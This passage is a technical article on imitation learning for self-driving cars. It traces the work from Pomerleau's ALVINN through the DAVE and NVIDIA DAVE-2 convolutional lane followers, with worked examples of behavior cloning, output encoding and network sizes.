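# Imitation learning for end-to-end driving: from ALVINN to convolutional lane followers, and the upper bound set by expert data

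## Learning to drive by copying a driver

Imitation learning is a family of machine learning methods in which a program learns a behavior from recordings of an expert performing it. For driving, the recordings pair a car's sensor data at each moment with what the driver did. A neural network then learns to produce the driver's response from the sensor data alone. Dean Pomerleau of Carnegie Mellon University built an early system of this kind, ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network). In *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, he reports that it learned to steer a modified Chevy van in about five minutes while a person drove. In *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016) describe how a team at the chip company NVIDIA later trained a much larger network this way to steer on public roads. The approach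 has lasted partly because human driving logs are abundant. In *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) still rank copying them as the most scalable way to train a driving system.

### Observations, actions and policies

At every instant a driver takes in a scene and controls the wheel and pedals. The observation, *o*, is the information that arrives at that instant, such as one camera image plus the current speed. The action is written *a*. A policy is a function that gives an action for every observation. In a learned policy, the function is a neural network with adjustable weights, written together as θ, and the network's action is π_θ(o). Training means finding good values for the weights, of which the NVIDIA network has about 250,000.

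An observation contains only part of the state. For example, a camera image does not show a cyclist hidden behind a parked truck. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) notes that the standard algorithms can run on either observations or states, though missing information can make the result worse.

Designers can represent the driving action in different ways. ALVINN has 30 output units, each standing for a steering direction from sharp left to sharp right. Bojarski and colleagues use a single number, 1/r, where r is the turning radius in meters. This value is zero on a straight road, negative for left turns and positive for right turns. Many newer systems output a short path for a conventional controller to follow.

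The expert is whoever or whatever supplies the actions to be copied. It need not be especially skilled, and Santana points out that demonstrators hesitate and overshoot turns. It need not be human either. In *Investigating Behavior Cloning from Few Demonstrations for Autonomous Driving* (Antonelo, Couto and colleagues, 2025), the expert was a program in the driving simulator CARLA that followed a dense line of points along the route, braked at red lights and pulled away at green ones. It drove ten routes while the researchers stored ten observation-action pairs per second, which produced 21,287 pairs from about 36 minutes and 8 kilometers of driving.

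### Behavior cloning

The simplest form of imitation learning treats such a collection as an ordinary supervised learning problem, with the observation as the input and the expert's action as the correct answer. This is behavior cloning. Given N recorded pairs (o_i, a_i), it looks for the weights that minimize the average loss:

$$\theta^{*}=\arg\min_{\theta}\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell\big(a_i,\;\pi_\theta(o_i)\big)$$

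The loss ℓ measures how far the network's action is from the expert's. For steering, it is usually the squared difference between the two.

In one training step, the network receives a camera frame from a bend and computes a steering command of 0.015, a turn with a radius of about 67 meters. The recorded driver steered 0.020, a radius of 50 meters, so the car would have run wide under the network's command. The error is 0.005 and the squared error 0.000025. The backpropagation algorithm then works from the output layer back toward the input, computing how much the squared error would change if each weight rose slightly. These sensitivities form the gradient. Training shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error, then repeats the process with the next frames.

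Suppose a network has a single weight w, and its output is w times its input. If w is 0.5, the input is 2 and the driver's action is 3, then the output is 1 and the squared error is 4. The gradient of the error with respect to w is 2 × (1 − 3) × 2 = −8. With a step size of 0.05, w rises by 0.4 to 0.9, the output becomes 1.8 and the squared error drops to 1.44. Real training repeatedly updates all the weights at once, normally averaging the gradient over a small random batch of pairs.

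The objective does not include lanes, collisions or destinations, so an error of 0.005 adds the same amount to the loss on an empty plain as beside a concrete wall. Because the loss is an average, common situations dominate it. Antonelo and colleagues found this problem with traffic lights. Most of their expert's driving was straight ahead at constant acceleration, and pulling away after a light turned green was the rarest action in the set. They trained one network with the plain average and another with each pair weighted in inverse proportion to how common its action was. In the town where the expert had recorded its routes, the reweighted network matched the expert's maximum driving score, while the plain one averaged 81. The demonstrations and the architecture were identical, so the gap came from the weighting.

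### Learning from reward instead

In reinforcement learning, the system adjusts its policy to increase a reward for how well it performs, instead of copying a driver's actions. Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Drive in a Day*, taught a small electric car to follow a lane this way. The reward was the distance the car covered before the safety driver took over. The algorithm randomly varied its commands to try alternatives, and each takeover ended a trial. After 11 trials and 15 minutes of training, the car drove the whole 250-meter test road without a takeover. A policy of going straight at constant speed needed 11 takeovers on the same road.

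No one told the network which steering angle was correct, so it had to learn which actions were bad by taking them. *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (2019) states that this typically requires millions of trial runs or a faithful simulation, whereas behavior cloning can learn safely from recordings. Kendall and colleagues used only 11 trials, but they had tuned the algorithm's settings in a simulator beforehand, and any trial ended when the car exceeded 10 kilometers per hour.

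Inverse reinforcement learning, like behavior cloning, starts from demonstrations, but it uses them to infer a reward function that represents what the driver was trying to achieve. That function can then be used to derive a policy. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng chose driving as their example of a task whose reward is hard to write down, because a driver trades off many things at once without stating how much weight each one gets.

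Huang, Wu and Lv (2020), in *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, estimate those rates for individual drivers in recordings of highway traffic. They model the reward of a path as a weighted sum of features such as speed, comfort and risk. For each recorded situation, they generate a set of paths the driver could have taken and assume the probability of choosing a path is proportional to e raised to its reward. If staying behind a truck has reward 1 and overtaking has reward 2, the model gives overtaking a probability of e²/(e¹ + e²), or about 73 percent. If the recordings show the driver staying behind more often than that, the fitting procedure shifts the weights to favor staying behind. A planner can then apply the fitted weights, which describe one driver's preferences, to situations that driver never met.

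Several reward functions can produce the same best behavior, as the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains, so a driver's actions do not identify a single one. A driver who never overtakes may be saving fuel or may be afraid of the oncoming lane, and recordings from a busy road cannot show which. Behavior cloning avoids this ambiguity because it copies the driver's actions without inferring the reasons for them.

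### End-to-end driving and modular pipelines

Most industrial systems have divided the work among separate modules. Kapse (2026), in *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures*, lists sensing, perception (finding lanes, cars and signs), predicting what other road users will do, planning a path, and controlling the actuators. Engineers can inspect each module and trace a fault to it. But mistakes pass from one module to the next, so a misread traffic light leads to a wrong plan and possibly a collision. A perception module with excellent detection scores may also be good at detecting things that matter little to the planner.

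End-to-end driving uses one trained network to turn sensor input into a control command or planned path. Bojarski and colleagues argued that this should eventually perform better than a pipeline, because training adjusts every internal step to improve the final output. In a pipeline, each step is optimized for an intermediate target that people chose because it was easy to understand. Their network learned to detect the outline of a road although its only training signal was the steering angle. The drawback is that it is hard to tell which part of the network caused a bad decision.

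The term "end-to-end" has since broadened. Guan and colleagues apply it to systems that keep internal maps, object lists or predictions, as long as training ties those parts to the driving output.

"End-to-end" describes a system's structure and "imitation" describes how it learns, so a system can have one property without the other. Kendall and colleagues' car was end-to-end but learned from reward. Antonelo and colleagues trained their policy purely by behavior cloning, but its input is a top-down image of the road, route and traffic lights that the simulator draws from its own map, so most of the perception is done before the network runs.

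### Lane following

Lane following means keeping the car in its lane, without choosing a route, turning at junctions or negotiating with traffic. For their training set, Bojarski and colleagues kept only the frames in which the driver was staying in a lane. They also left out lane changes and turns from one road to another when they reported how much of the time the car steered itself on real roads.

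The restriction makes the copying problem much easier, because the image nearly determines the right action. At a fork, the image no longer does this. Suppose half the recorded drivers went left with a steering command of −0.1 and half went right with +0.1, all from the same view. A network that always goes right has an average squared error of 0.02, while one that drives straight at the divider has an error of 0.01, the lowest possible. Minimizing squared error therefore teaches the network an action that no driver took. Researchers have dealt with this by adding a command such as "turn left" to the observation, a method called conditional imitation learning.

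Lane following is a small part of driving, and Guan and colleagues consider the question of whether imitation can achieve it settled. It is still the clearest place to study how copying a driver works and how it fails, because it involves few other parts of driving.

### One meter off center

In open-loop evaluation, the tester feeds a driving policy recorded observations and compares its actions with the expert's. In closed-loop evaluation, the policy drives on a road or in a simulator, so its actions affect what it observes next.

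On a straight highway, a network's steering might be off by a constant curvature of 0.001 per meter, which is the curve of a circle one kilometer in radius. In an open-loop test, the tester measures this error on each recorded frame. Every frame shows the car in the middle of the lane, because the human driver kept it there, so the error stays at 0.001 throughout the recording.

In closed loop, the network's steering moves the car, and a small error adds up. The sideways displacement is roughly half the curvature error times the square of the distance traveled, so an error of 0.001 per meter puts the car one meter off center after 45 meters, a little over two seconds. The camera now shows the lane from a position that a careful driver seldom occupies. One network might steer back toward the middle while another holds its course and leaves the road, yet both can have exactly the same open-loop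 score if the recordings contain no frame from one meter off center.

This is why *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) treats open-loop scores as auxiliary indicators. They cannot measure how errors accumulate or whether the system can recover from them. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) makes the same distinction and adds that, for safety, closed-loop evaluation is limited to simulation. That is fair for dangerous situations, which are too risky to stage on a public road, but too strong for lane following. Both the NVIDIA team and Kendall and colleagues let their networks steer real cars with a person ready to take over.

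The simulator of Bojarski and colleagues is partly closed-loop. It plays back recorded video but shifts each frame to show what the camera would have captured had the network been steering, and it resets the car whenever it strays more than one meter from the center of the lane. The network's steering therefore changes the frames it receives next, but the other vehicles in the video do not react to the car.

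A network that copies a driver well on recordings may still drive badly. Pomerleau had already identified part of the reason. A person who keeps the van centered never demonstrates how to get back to the center, so the network meets situations that its training data left out. This mismatch is called covariate shift.

Behavior cloning trains a model only to match the expert, which suggests that the expert's skill limits how well the model can drive. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025) roughly agree in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, writing that an imitator is not generally meant to outperform its expert, but they also list methods designed to do so.

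## ALVINN, a small network trained while a person drove

ALVINN steered the Navlab, a van that served as Carnegie Mellon's mobile laboratory. Pomerleau's doctoral thesis, *Neural Network Perception for Mobile Robot Guidance* (1992), lists the van's equipment: color cameras facing forward and backward, a scanning laser rangefinder to measure distances ahead, an inertial navigation system to track the van's position, three workstations, and a processor that operated the steering wheel and accelerator. A person could also drive the van normally, which later allowed Pomerleau to use a human driver as the expert, but the first version of ALVINN learned without a human driver.

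### The 1988 version and its artificial roads

A neural network consists of units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds the results, and passes the sum through a function that keeps it within a fixed range. Pomerleau's 1988 conference paper *ALVINN* describes a network with 1,217 input units. Of these, 960 held a video image of 30 by 32 pixels, taken only from the camera's blue channel because it gave the strongest contrast between the road and its surroundings. Another 256 held an 8 by 32 image from the laser rangefinder, with higher values for closer objects.

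The remaining input was a road-intensity feedback unit, which indicated whether the road in the previous image was lighter or darker than the ground beside it. The inputs fed a middle layer of 29 hidden units, which fed 46 outputs. Forty-five outputs represented steering directions, and the other gave the road's relative brightness, which went back into the feedback input for the next image. The network had about 36,600 weights.

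Pomerleau thought it impractical to collect enough real images, because they would have had to cover many kinds of road, weather and lighting, and any change in the camera's angle would have meant starting again. Instead, he wrote a program that laid out a stretch of road as seen from above and projected it through a model of the camera to get the view from the van. Nearly 200 parameters controlled features such as the road's curvature, width and brightness, the van's position, and the shadows and obstacles. Because the program had placed the road, its exact position was known, and a formula could serve as the expert. For each image, the formula calculated the curvature of the path that would bring the van to the center of the road seven meters ahead.

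Pomerleau trained the network on 1,200 of these scenes, going through the set 40 times. The road's relative brightness seldom changes from one image to the next, so the network could have reduced its error by copying the feedback input to the feedback output. To prevent this, he set the feedback input at random early in training, making the network rely on the image alone.

On new artificial images, the trained network steered within two output units of the correct direction about 90 percent of the time. On a real 400-meter path through a wooded part of the campus, in sunny fall weather, it drove the van at half a meter per second. Another group at Carnegie Mellon had reached one meter per second on the same course with hand-written image processing, but that program ran on the Warp supercomputer, while ALVINN ran on an ordinary Sun workstation. According to Pomerleau, training took half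 an hour once the road generator existed, whereas the hand-written systems took many months of programming and tuning to reach similar performance.

The network trained on artificial scenes eventually drove the same path at 1.8 meters per second, in snow, rain, sun and cloud. Pomerleau converts this speed to 3.5 miles per hour in his 1990 paper *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, but 1.8 meters per second is 4 miles per hour, the figure in his thesis.

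By then he had given up on artificial training data. Generating the scenes took about six hours of computing, and training on them took 45 minutes on the Warp. The network also did badly where the real road differed from the artificial ones. For example, it handled sharp bends poorly when the artificial roads curved less than the test road. He could have added sharper bends, but a generator for highways or open country would have been far more complicated than the one he had.

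### A network with 3,994 weights

The later ALVINN networks were much simpler. Pomerleau had tested the 1988 network with a constant, obstacle-free image in place of the live rangefinder data, and it drove just as well, so for road following he kept only the camera. He also removed the feedback unit, which proved unnecessary. The simplified network took one image of 30 by 32 pixels and had a single hidden layer and 30 steering outputs. The hidden layer had five units in the 1990 paper and four in the thesis.

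In the version with four hidden units, each hidden unit receives the 960 pixels and a bias, a constant input that shifts the unit's response up or down. That makes 961 × 4 = 3,844 weights. Each of the 30 outputs receives the four hidden units' values and a bias, which adds 5 × 30 = 150 weights. The image therefore affects the steering only through those four values. Waibel's lecture slides, *ALVINN*, give the same total of 3,994 weights, about a ninth as many as in the 1988 network and less than a sixtieth as many as in NVIDIA's.

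Pomerleau tried many other designs, with up to two hidden layers and 70 hidden units. Networks with fewer than four hidden units steered less accurately, especially on highways, where the important features are thin painted lines. Larger networks took longer to train and were not significantly better. Their extra hidden units tended to duplicate the ones already there.

Before the camera image reached the network, ALVINN divided its 480 by 512 pixels into blocks of 16 by 16, one for each input unit. It averaged a random sample of about 3 percent of the pixels in each block, or roughly eight pixels. It then set the darkest 5 percent of the reduced image to −1 and the brightest 5 percent to 1, and scaled the rest to values in between.

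Shadows made this harder. A shadow across the road can look like the edge of the road, so Pomerleau combined the red, green and blue values R, G and B of each pixel in a way that hides most shadows:

$$p=\frac{B}{255}+\frac{B}{R+G+B}$$

The first term is the pixel's blue brightness, which falls in shadow. The second is blue's share of the total light, which rises in shadow because shaded ground gets its light from the blue sky. Suppose pavement has red, green and blue values of 100, 100 and 100 in sunlight and 50, 60 and 80 in shadow. The sunlit pavement gets 0.39 + 0.33 = 0.72, and the shaded pavement gets 0.31 + 0.42 = 0.73. Grass with values of 80, 110 and 50 gets 0.40, so the road still stands out. Pomerleau checked this choice by training a network on all three colors without the formula. The network learned to weight blue positively and red and green negatively, which closely approximated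 his formula, but training took six times as long.

### Steering as a hill of activation

The simplest steering output would be a single unit whose value runs from −1 for sharp left to 1 for sharp right, but cues for a hard left and a hard right would then cancel out, as at a fork. The network could instead have 30 units and be trained to switch on only the one closest to the correct direction. But then a tiny shift of the road in the image can require one unit to go fully off and its neighbor fully on, which is hard to learn from two nearly identical pictures.

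Pomerleau trained the 30 outputs to form a bell-shaped hill centered on the correct direction:

$$x_i=e^{-d_i^{2}/10}$$

Here x_i is the target value for output unit i, and d_i is that unit's distance from the correct direction, counted in units. The number 10, which he found by experiment, sets the width of the hill. If the correct direction is exactly at unit 20, that unit's target is 1, the targets for units 19 and 21 are 0.90, and those for units 18 and 22 are 0.67.

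The correct direction can also fall between two units. If it is halfway between units 19 and 20, each is half a unit away and has a target of e^(−0.25/10), or 0.98. Units 18 and 21 are 1.5 units away and have a target of 0.80. The next three pairs outward have targets of 0.54, 0.29 and 0.13. Together, the two equal highest targets represent a direction between the units. Moving the correct direction by a whole unit changes no target by more than about 0.27, so similar images have similar targets.

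To get a single steering direction, ALVINN finds the most active output unit and computes the center of mass of the hill of activity around it, as Pomerleau describes in *Neural Network Vision for Robot Driving*. The units at the two ends represent turns with a radius of 20 meters, or a curvature of 0.05 per meter, and the curvature falls evenly to zero in the middle.

Suppose units 17 to 22 have activations of 0.5, 0.8, 1.0, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the rest are near zero. The center of mass is the average of the unit numbers weighted by activation:

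$$\frac{17(0.5)+18(0.8)+19(1.0)+20(0.9)+21(0.7)+22(0.4)}{0.5+0.8+1.0+0.9+0.7+0.4}=\frac{83.4}{4.3}\approx 19.4$$

The center of mass, 19.4, is 3.9 units to the right of straight ahead, which is 15.5, the midpoint of the 30 units. Each unit adds 0.05 ÷ 14.5, or about 0.0034 per meter, of curvature, so the command is a curvature of 0.0134 per meter, a right turn with a radius of about 74 meters. If ALVINN had used the most active unit, number 19, the radius would have been 83 meters, and the next tighter turn available would have had a radius of 64 meters. In his thesis, Pomerleau replaced the center of mass with a closely related method that fits an ideal bell curve to the outputs and steers toward its peak.

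He compared the three output designs in an open-loop test on one single-lane road. He trained four networks of each design on 100 images and tested them on 66 images from another stretch of the road. With the bell-shaped output, the steering differed from the human driver's by an average of 0.0030 per meter. The average difference was 34 percent higher for networks trained to turn on only one of the 30 units, and 59 percent higher for networks with a single output unit.

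### Training on the fly

By 1990 Pomerleau was training ALVINN while a person drove the van. The input was the current camera image, and the target was a hill of activation across the output units, centered on the direction the person was steering. He called this training "on-the-fly". It is behavior cloning, but the network learns during the drive rather than from a finished recording.

Learning from each image as it arrives creates a problem, because successive images are so similar. On a long straight stretch, every update pushes the network toward steering straight, and it loses what it learned on the curves. Pomerleau dealt with this by keeping a stock of 200 training patterns in the computer's memory and replacing only a few at a time. The thesis describes a cycle with four steps:

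1. The computer digitizes the current camera image, shrinks it to 30 by 32 pixels and pairs it with the person's steering direction.
2. It makes 14 altered copies that show the road as if the van were farther to one side or pointing at a different angle, each with a steering direction adjusted to match. These give the network examples of getting back to the center of the road.
3. The 15 new patterns replace 15 of the 200 in memory.
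4. Backpropagation makes one forward and one backward pass over all 200 patterns and updates the weights.

A cycle took about 2.5 seconds, with the work divided among the van's three workstations. After about 100 cycles, or four minutes, the network could drive. The 1990 version needed only about 50 cycles, but it trained on a single workstation and took five minutes. At the training speed of 4 miles per hour, the van covered a little over 500 meters in that time.

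ALVINN trained on very little data. A hundred cycles use 100 camera images, which become 1,500 patterns with the altered copies. Each cycle replaces 15 of the 200 patterns in memory, so a pattern stays for about 13 cycles on average and the network trains on it about 13 times.

Pomerleau tried several rules for choosing which patterns to discard. Discarding the oldest fills the memory with right turns during a long right-hand bend, and discarding at random only slows this down. In the 1991 paper on efficient training, he discarded the ten patterns that the network already handled best and five at random. The random discards were meant to clear out moments when the driver had steered badly. In his thesis he settled on a simpler rule, which keeps the average steering direction of the 200 patterns as close as possible to straight ahead. If the memory contains too many right turns and a left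 turn arrives, it replaces one of the right turns. This rule assumes that left and right turns are equally common in the long run.

He also made two changes to the standard backpropagation algorithm to speed up learning. One was momentum, which carries part of each weight's previous change into the next, and he increased it steadily during training. The other was to scale each weight's changes according to how many connections enter the unit it leads to. A hidden unit in ALVINN has 961 incoming connections, while an output unit has only a handful.

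Once training ended, steering required only a forward pass through the network, so ALVINN could process 25 images per second.

### Roads, speeds and a 21-mile run

In 1990 Pomerleau reported that ALVINN had driven on a dirt access road, a paved bicycle path, a suburban street and a lined two-lane highway. It drove at up to 20 miles per hour, the limit of the Navlab's hydraulic drive, and covered up to half a mile at a time before reaching a dead end or a difficult intersection. Pomerleau's thesis, dated February 1992, covers more situations, each with its own network.

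| Situation | Sensor | Top speed |
|---|---|---|
| Paved single-lane path | Video camera | 10 mph |
| Same path, driving in reverse | Rear video camera | 10 mph |
| Same path at night | Laser, measuring reflected light | 6 mph |
| Unlined two-lane suburban street | Video camera | 13 mph |
| Street with parked cars | Laser, measuring distance | 5 mph |
| Highway | Video camera | 55 mph |

The path was a demanding test because it averaged 2.9 meters wide and the vehicle was 2.55 meters wide. A network learned to drive it in about three minutes and could then drive it in the opposite direction too, which suggests that it had not just memorized the sequence of turns. In Pomerleau's measurements, ALVINN kept to the center of the path almost as accurately as the human driver. In reverse gear, the network drove faster than the human driver, who could stay reliably centered using the mirrors only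 up to 7 miles per hour.

The laser networks were slower because the laser produced only two images per second. For night driving, Pomerleau trained a network in daylight, when the driver could see, and then ran it in the dark. The laser supplied its own light, so the images looked the same day and night.

Networks trained in sun, cloud or rain could drive in the other two conditions but not in snow, and networks trained in snow could not drive without it. In the processed image, the road appears brighter than the ground beside it on a clear day, but darker when there is snow on the ground. Pomerleau trained one network to drive both with and without snow by giving it a prepared set of images from each condition, but decided that such a rare change did not justify the extra training time.

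The highway runs used Navlab II, a ruggedized successor to the original van. Pomerleau increased the radius of the sharpest turn that the outputs could represent from 20 meters to 100. This made the steps between neighboring output units five times finer and removed the risk of a sudden swerve into another lane. After two miles of training, the network steered in the left lane at up to 55 miles per hour, which was both the vehicle's top speed and the legal limit in Pennsylvania.

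ALVINN made two runs of just over 10 miles and one of 21.2 miles, the longest in the thesis. On that run it averaged 45 miles per hour on an old stretch of highway, and 14 cars passed it without disturbing the network. The safety driver took over when the width of the road changed. The previous distance record for autonomous driving, set by Ernst Dickmanns's group in Germany, was 12 miles on newly paved autobahn that was closed to other traffic. Pomerleau (1993), in *Knowledge-based Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Robot Driving*, still gave 55 miles per hour as the system's top speed.

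### Combining networks

Separate networks for different roads trained faster and drove better than one network for everything, but the system needed a way to choose among them. Pomerleau's first rule, in 1990, chose between a network that followed the road by video and one that avoided obstacles using the laser rangefinder. The road follower steered unless the obstacle network output a sharp turn.

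He then added a map on which a person had marked places where the road changed. When the van crossed a mark, the map program sent a message to a rule-based arbitrator, which might switch from the one-lane network to the two-lane network. At intersections, the arbitrator followed the route planned on the map. With this system the van drove half a mile through a suburban neighborhood, passed through three intersections, swerved around parked cars, and stopped one meter from its destination.

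The system needed a detailed, accurate map and the van's exact position. Other researchers had trained an additional network to weigh the outputs of several specialists, but adding a new specialist would have meant retraining that network with examples from every type of road. Pomerleau looked for a measure of each network's reliability that he could calculate from the network alone.

Pomerleau used the shape of the network's output to estimate how reliable its steering was. On a familiar kind of road, the 30 outputs form a single hill. At a fork they form two, and on an unfamiliar kind of road the hill tends to lose its peak. He found the ideal hill that best fitted the outputs and added up the squared differences between the two, using the output values before the final function limits them to a fixed range. Over several types of road, this sum had an average correlation of 0.82 with the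 size of the network's steering errors. For a network designed to turn on only one output unit, the correlation was about 0.3.

The arbitrator could pick the network with the cleanest hill for the current road, and it switched to a laser network when the video signal failed. At a fork, the map only had to supply the direction, such as "right", and the arbitrator steered toward the hill on that side. The van completed a 400-meter course with three intersections this way.

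The shape of the output can be misleading, though. Pomerleau showed a network an artificial road with a long gap in the right lane marker, and the output looked as clean as it did for an intact road. He therefore tested a second method, in which extra output units learn to reproduce the input image. A small hidden layer can store only the kinds of features that were common in training, so a poor copy indicates an unfamiliar scene. On one stretch of road, the error in the copy correlated with the steering error at 0.92, compared with 0.90 for the shape of the output in the same network. The difference is too small to show that one method is better, but the copy also shows which part of the image is unusual.

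### ALVINN, RALPH and the 1995 trip

In July 1995 a later Carnegie Mellon vehicle, Navlab 5, crossed the United States from Pittsburgh to San Diego. RALPH, the Rapidly Adapting Lateral Position Handler, did the steering, not ALVINN, and the researchers operated the throttle and brake themselves (Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute, *Navlab 5*). RALPH was newly devised at the time (Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute, 2015). *Rapidly Adapting Machine Vision for Automated Vehicle Steering* (Pomerleau and Jochem, 1996) also credits it with the 2,850-mile drive. Pomerleau and Todd Jochem, then a doctoral student, made the trip in a modified Pontiac, leaving on July 23 according to Carnegie Mellon University.

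The names add to the confusion, since Pomerleau's 1990 paper on ALVINN also has "Rapidly Adapting" in its title. Unlike ALVINN, *RALPH* (Pomerleau, 1995) divides steering into three steps: sampling the image, determining the road's curvature, and determining the vehicle's offset from the lane center. It then combines the curvature and offset into a steering command. A person chose those two intermediate quantities, which makes RALPH closer to a modular pipeline than to an end-to-end network. The cross-country trip was a major achievement in camera-based lane keeping, but it is not evidence of how far a network can drive by copying a person.

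## Convolutional lane followers from DAVE to PilotNet

ALVINN kept its network small by shrinking the camera image to 960 pixels. Every hidden unit had its own weight for every pixel, so a sharper image would have required more weights and therefore more training examples. The number of weights depends less on image size in convolutional networks, which Yann LeCun and his colleagues at Bell Labs pioneered for reading handwritten digits. A series of projects, beginning with a model truck in 2003, applied these networks to driving.

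### What a convolution does

A unit in a convolutional layer takes its input from a small patch of the image, such as 3 by 3 pixels. It multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the nine products. The next unit does the same for the patch one pixel to the right, using the same nine weights, and so on until the patches cover the whole image. The shared weights are called a kernel, and the grid of results is called a feature map.

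Suppose a 3 × 3 kernel has −1 in its left column, 0 in the middle and 1 in the right. On a patch where the left two columns are grass with a brightness of 0.2 and the right column is pavement with a brightness of 0.6, the output is 3 × (0.6 − 0.2) = 1.2. On a patch of even grass or even pavement, the output is zero. The feature map therefore has high values along the left edge of the road, equally large negative values along the right edge, and zeros almost everywhere else. Backpropagation finds the weights, so no one has to design such a kernel. It adjusts each weight by combining the error signals from every position in the image.

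Weight sharing greatly reduces the number of weights in a layer. Net-Scale Technologies' *Autonomous Off-Road Vehicle Control Using End-to-End Learning* (2004) gives the example of a 3 by 3 kernel passing over a layer of 14 by 14 values. The next layer has 12 by 12 units and 1,296 connections, but only 9 different weights. A fully connected layer between the same two grids would have 196 × 144 = 28,224 weights.

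The gap in weights between convolutional and fully connected layers widens as the image grows. NVIDIA's 2016 steering network takes an image 200 pixels wide and 66 high, with three values per pixel, or 39,600 in total. Its first layer has 24 kernels, each covering 5 by 5 pixels across all three values, and needs 1,824 weights including biases. A fully connected layer with the same number of outputs would need about 2.9 billion. Even four fully connected hidden units, as in ALVINN, would need about 158,000.

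Shared weights suit road images because the edge of a road looks much the same wherever it appears. When the car drifts or the road bends, the edge moves to other pixels. In ALVINN, the weights for those pixels could learn about edges only from images that had an edge there, whereas a convolutional kernel that has learned to detect an edge in one place detects it everywhere. The feature map still records the edge's position, since moving the edge ten pixels to the left moves the high values in the map by the same amount, and later layers can turn that position into a steering command. Shared weights fit road images imperfectly because perspective makes a lane line wide at the bottom of the image and thin near the horizon, so a layer needs several kernels.

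### DAVE, a model truck in the backyard

DAVE, short for DARPA Autonomous Vehicle, was a radio-controlled truck about 50 centimeters long. DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, funded the project, which ran from September 2003 to June 2004 according to NYU's project page. The truck had to drive straight ahead across parks, yards and construction sites while steering around obstacles. It did not follow lanes, but two of its builders, Urs Muller and Beat Flepp, later started the NVIDIA project that produced a lane follower.

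In *Off-Road Obstacle Avoidance through End-to-End Learning*, LeCun, Muller and colleagues describe a small truck with two color cameras 11 centimeters apart and almost no onboard computing power. It sent video by radio to a PC, which ran the network and returned steering commands. To collect training data, a person wearing video goggles drove the truck with a joystick, using the view from one camera. The driver had to go straight when no obstacle was near and turn at about the same distance from every obstacle. This consistency matters because a network trained on squared error averages conflicting answers, as it would at a fork in the road.

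The team gathered about 127,000 pairs of left and right images, trained the network on 95,000 of them and kept 32,000 from other clips for testing. Radio noise or dropouts spoiled about 5 percent of the frames, which the team left in so that the network would train under realistic conditions.

The network received each pair as six planes of 149 by 58 values, three for each camera: one for brightness and two for color. It had six layers:

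1. Six feature maps with 3 by 3 kernels. One map used only the left camera, one used only the right, and four used both. An object's position differs between the two images by an amount that depends on its distance, so kernels that combined both cameras could respond to distance. This layer had 276 weights.
2. A layer that averaged neighboring values and shrank each map to 49 by 14, which made the network less sensitive to small shifts.
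3. Twenty-four feature maps with 5 by 3 kernels.
4. Another averaging layer, which left maps of only 9 by 4.
5. A layer of units that each drew on everything in those small maps.
6. Two outputs, one for "turn left" and one for "turn right".

The network had about 3.15 million connections and, by Net-Scale's count, 71,886 weights. LeCun and colleagues give the fifth layer 2,400 kernels of 9 by 4, which alone would have 86,400 weights, more than that total. Net-Scale's report gives it 1,920 kernels, or 69,120 weights, which fits. By either count, nearly all the weights were in this layer, which was fully connected to the one below it, and few were in the convolutions.

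DAVE's network received input from a single moment, although two successive frames would have made nearby obstacles easier to detect. Steering changes slowly, so the truck's current rate of turn predicts the driver's next command very well, and a network can work out that rate by comparing two frames. LeCun and colleagues expected a network trained on successive frames to repeat whatever turn the truck was making and drive in circles. Pomerleau had faced a similar problem in 1988, when his network could have copied its own feedback input instead of using the image.

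After four days of training, the network chose a different direction from the driver (left, straight or right) on 25.1 percent of training frames and 35.8 percent of test frames. These open-loop figures make DAVE look worse than it was, because they count it as an error to pass a tree on the left when the driver passed it on the right, or to start the same turn a moment earlier.

The same network matched the driver on 42 percent of test frames with the team's earlier recordings, compared with 64 percent with the new data. The earlier recordings came from months when the video link dropped out more often and the driver had less practice. Some of the gain may come from cleaner test images. Removing the second camera lowered accuracy by only about one and a half percentage points, though the team could construct scenes in which the one-camera network failed because it could not judge depth.

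Net-Scale's team also trained on 24,000 frames recorded while the network drove and a person corrected only its bad decisions. The resulting network drove straight ahead and almost never tried to avoid an obstacle, probably because most of these frames taught it to drive straight, according to the report. Giving weight only to the frames in which the person intervened improved the network, but it still performed worse than one trained with plain behavior cloning.

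Driving autonomously, DAVE could weave through clutter, and Net-Scale reports that it took one tight path that a human driver failed to repeat after several tries. It also crashed often. Bojarski and colleagues put its mean distance between crashes at about 20 meters in complex surroundings. *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (Bojarski, Chen and colleagues, 2020) reports that it tended to drive toward the sun when the sun was low. DAVE's results helped persuade DARPA to start a larger program on learning robots in December 2004, but the system could not replace a modular one.

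### DAVE-2, layer by layer

Muller and Flepp joined NVIDIA in February 2015 and set out to apply the same idea to cars on public roads, in a system they named DAVE-2. Its network begins with a normalization layer, which rescales the pixel values by a rule that training does not change. Five convolutional layers follow, which the team chose by trying different arrangements. In the first three, the kernel moves two pixels at a time instead of one, which roughly halves the height and width of the maps and replaces DAVE's averaging layers. Three fully connected layers then lead to a single output.

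A convolutional layer has (kernel height × kernel width × number of incoming maps + 1 bias) × number of kernels weights. The second convolutional layer therefore has (5 × 5 × 24 + 1) × 36 = 21,636 weights.

| Layer | Kernel | Step | Output (maps × height × width) | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normalization | none | none | 3 × 66 × 200 | 0 |
| Convolution 1 | 5 × 5 | 2 | 24 × 31 × 98 | 1,824 |
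| Convolution 2 | 5 × 5 | 2 | 36 × 14 × 47 | 21,636 |
| Convolution 3 | 5 × 5 | 2 | 48 × 5 × 22 | 43,248 |
| Convolution 4 | 3 × 3 | 1 | 64 × 3 × 20 | 27,712 |
| Convolution 5 | 3 × 3 | 1 | 64 × 1 × 18 | 36,928 |
| Fully connected 1 | all inputs | none | 100 | 115,300 |
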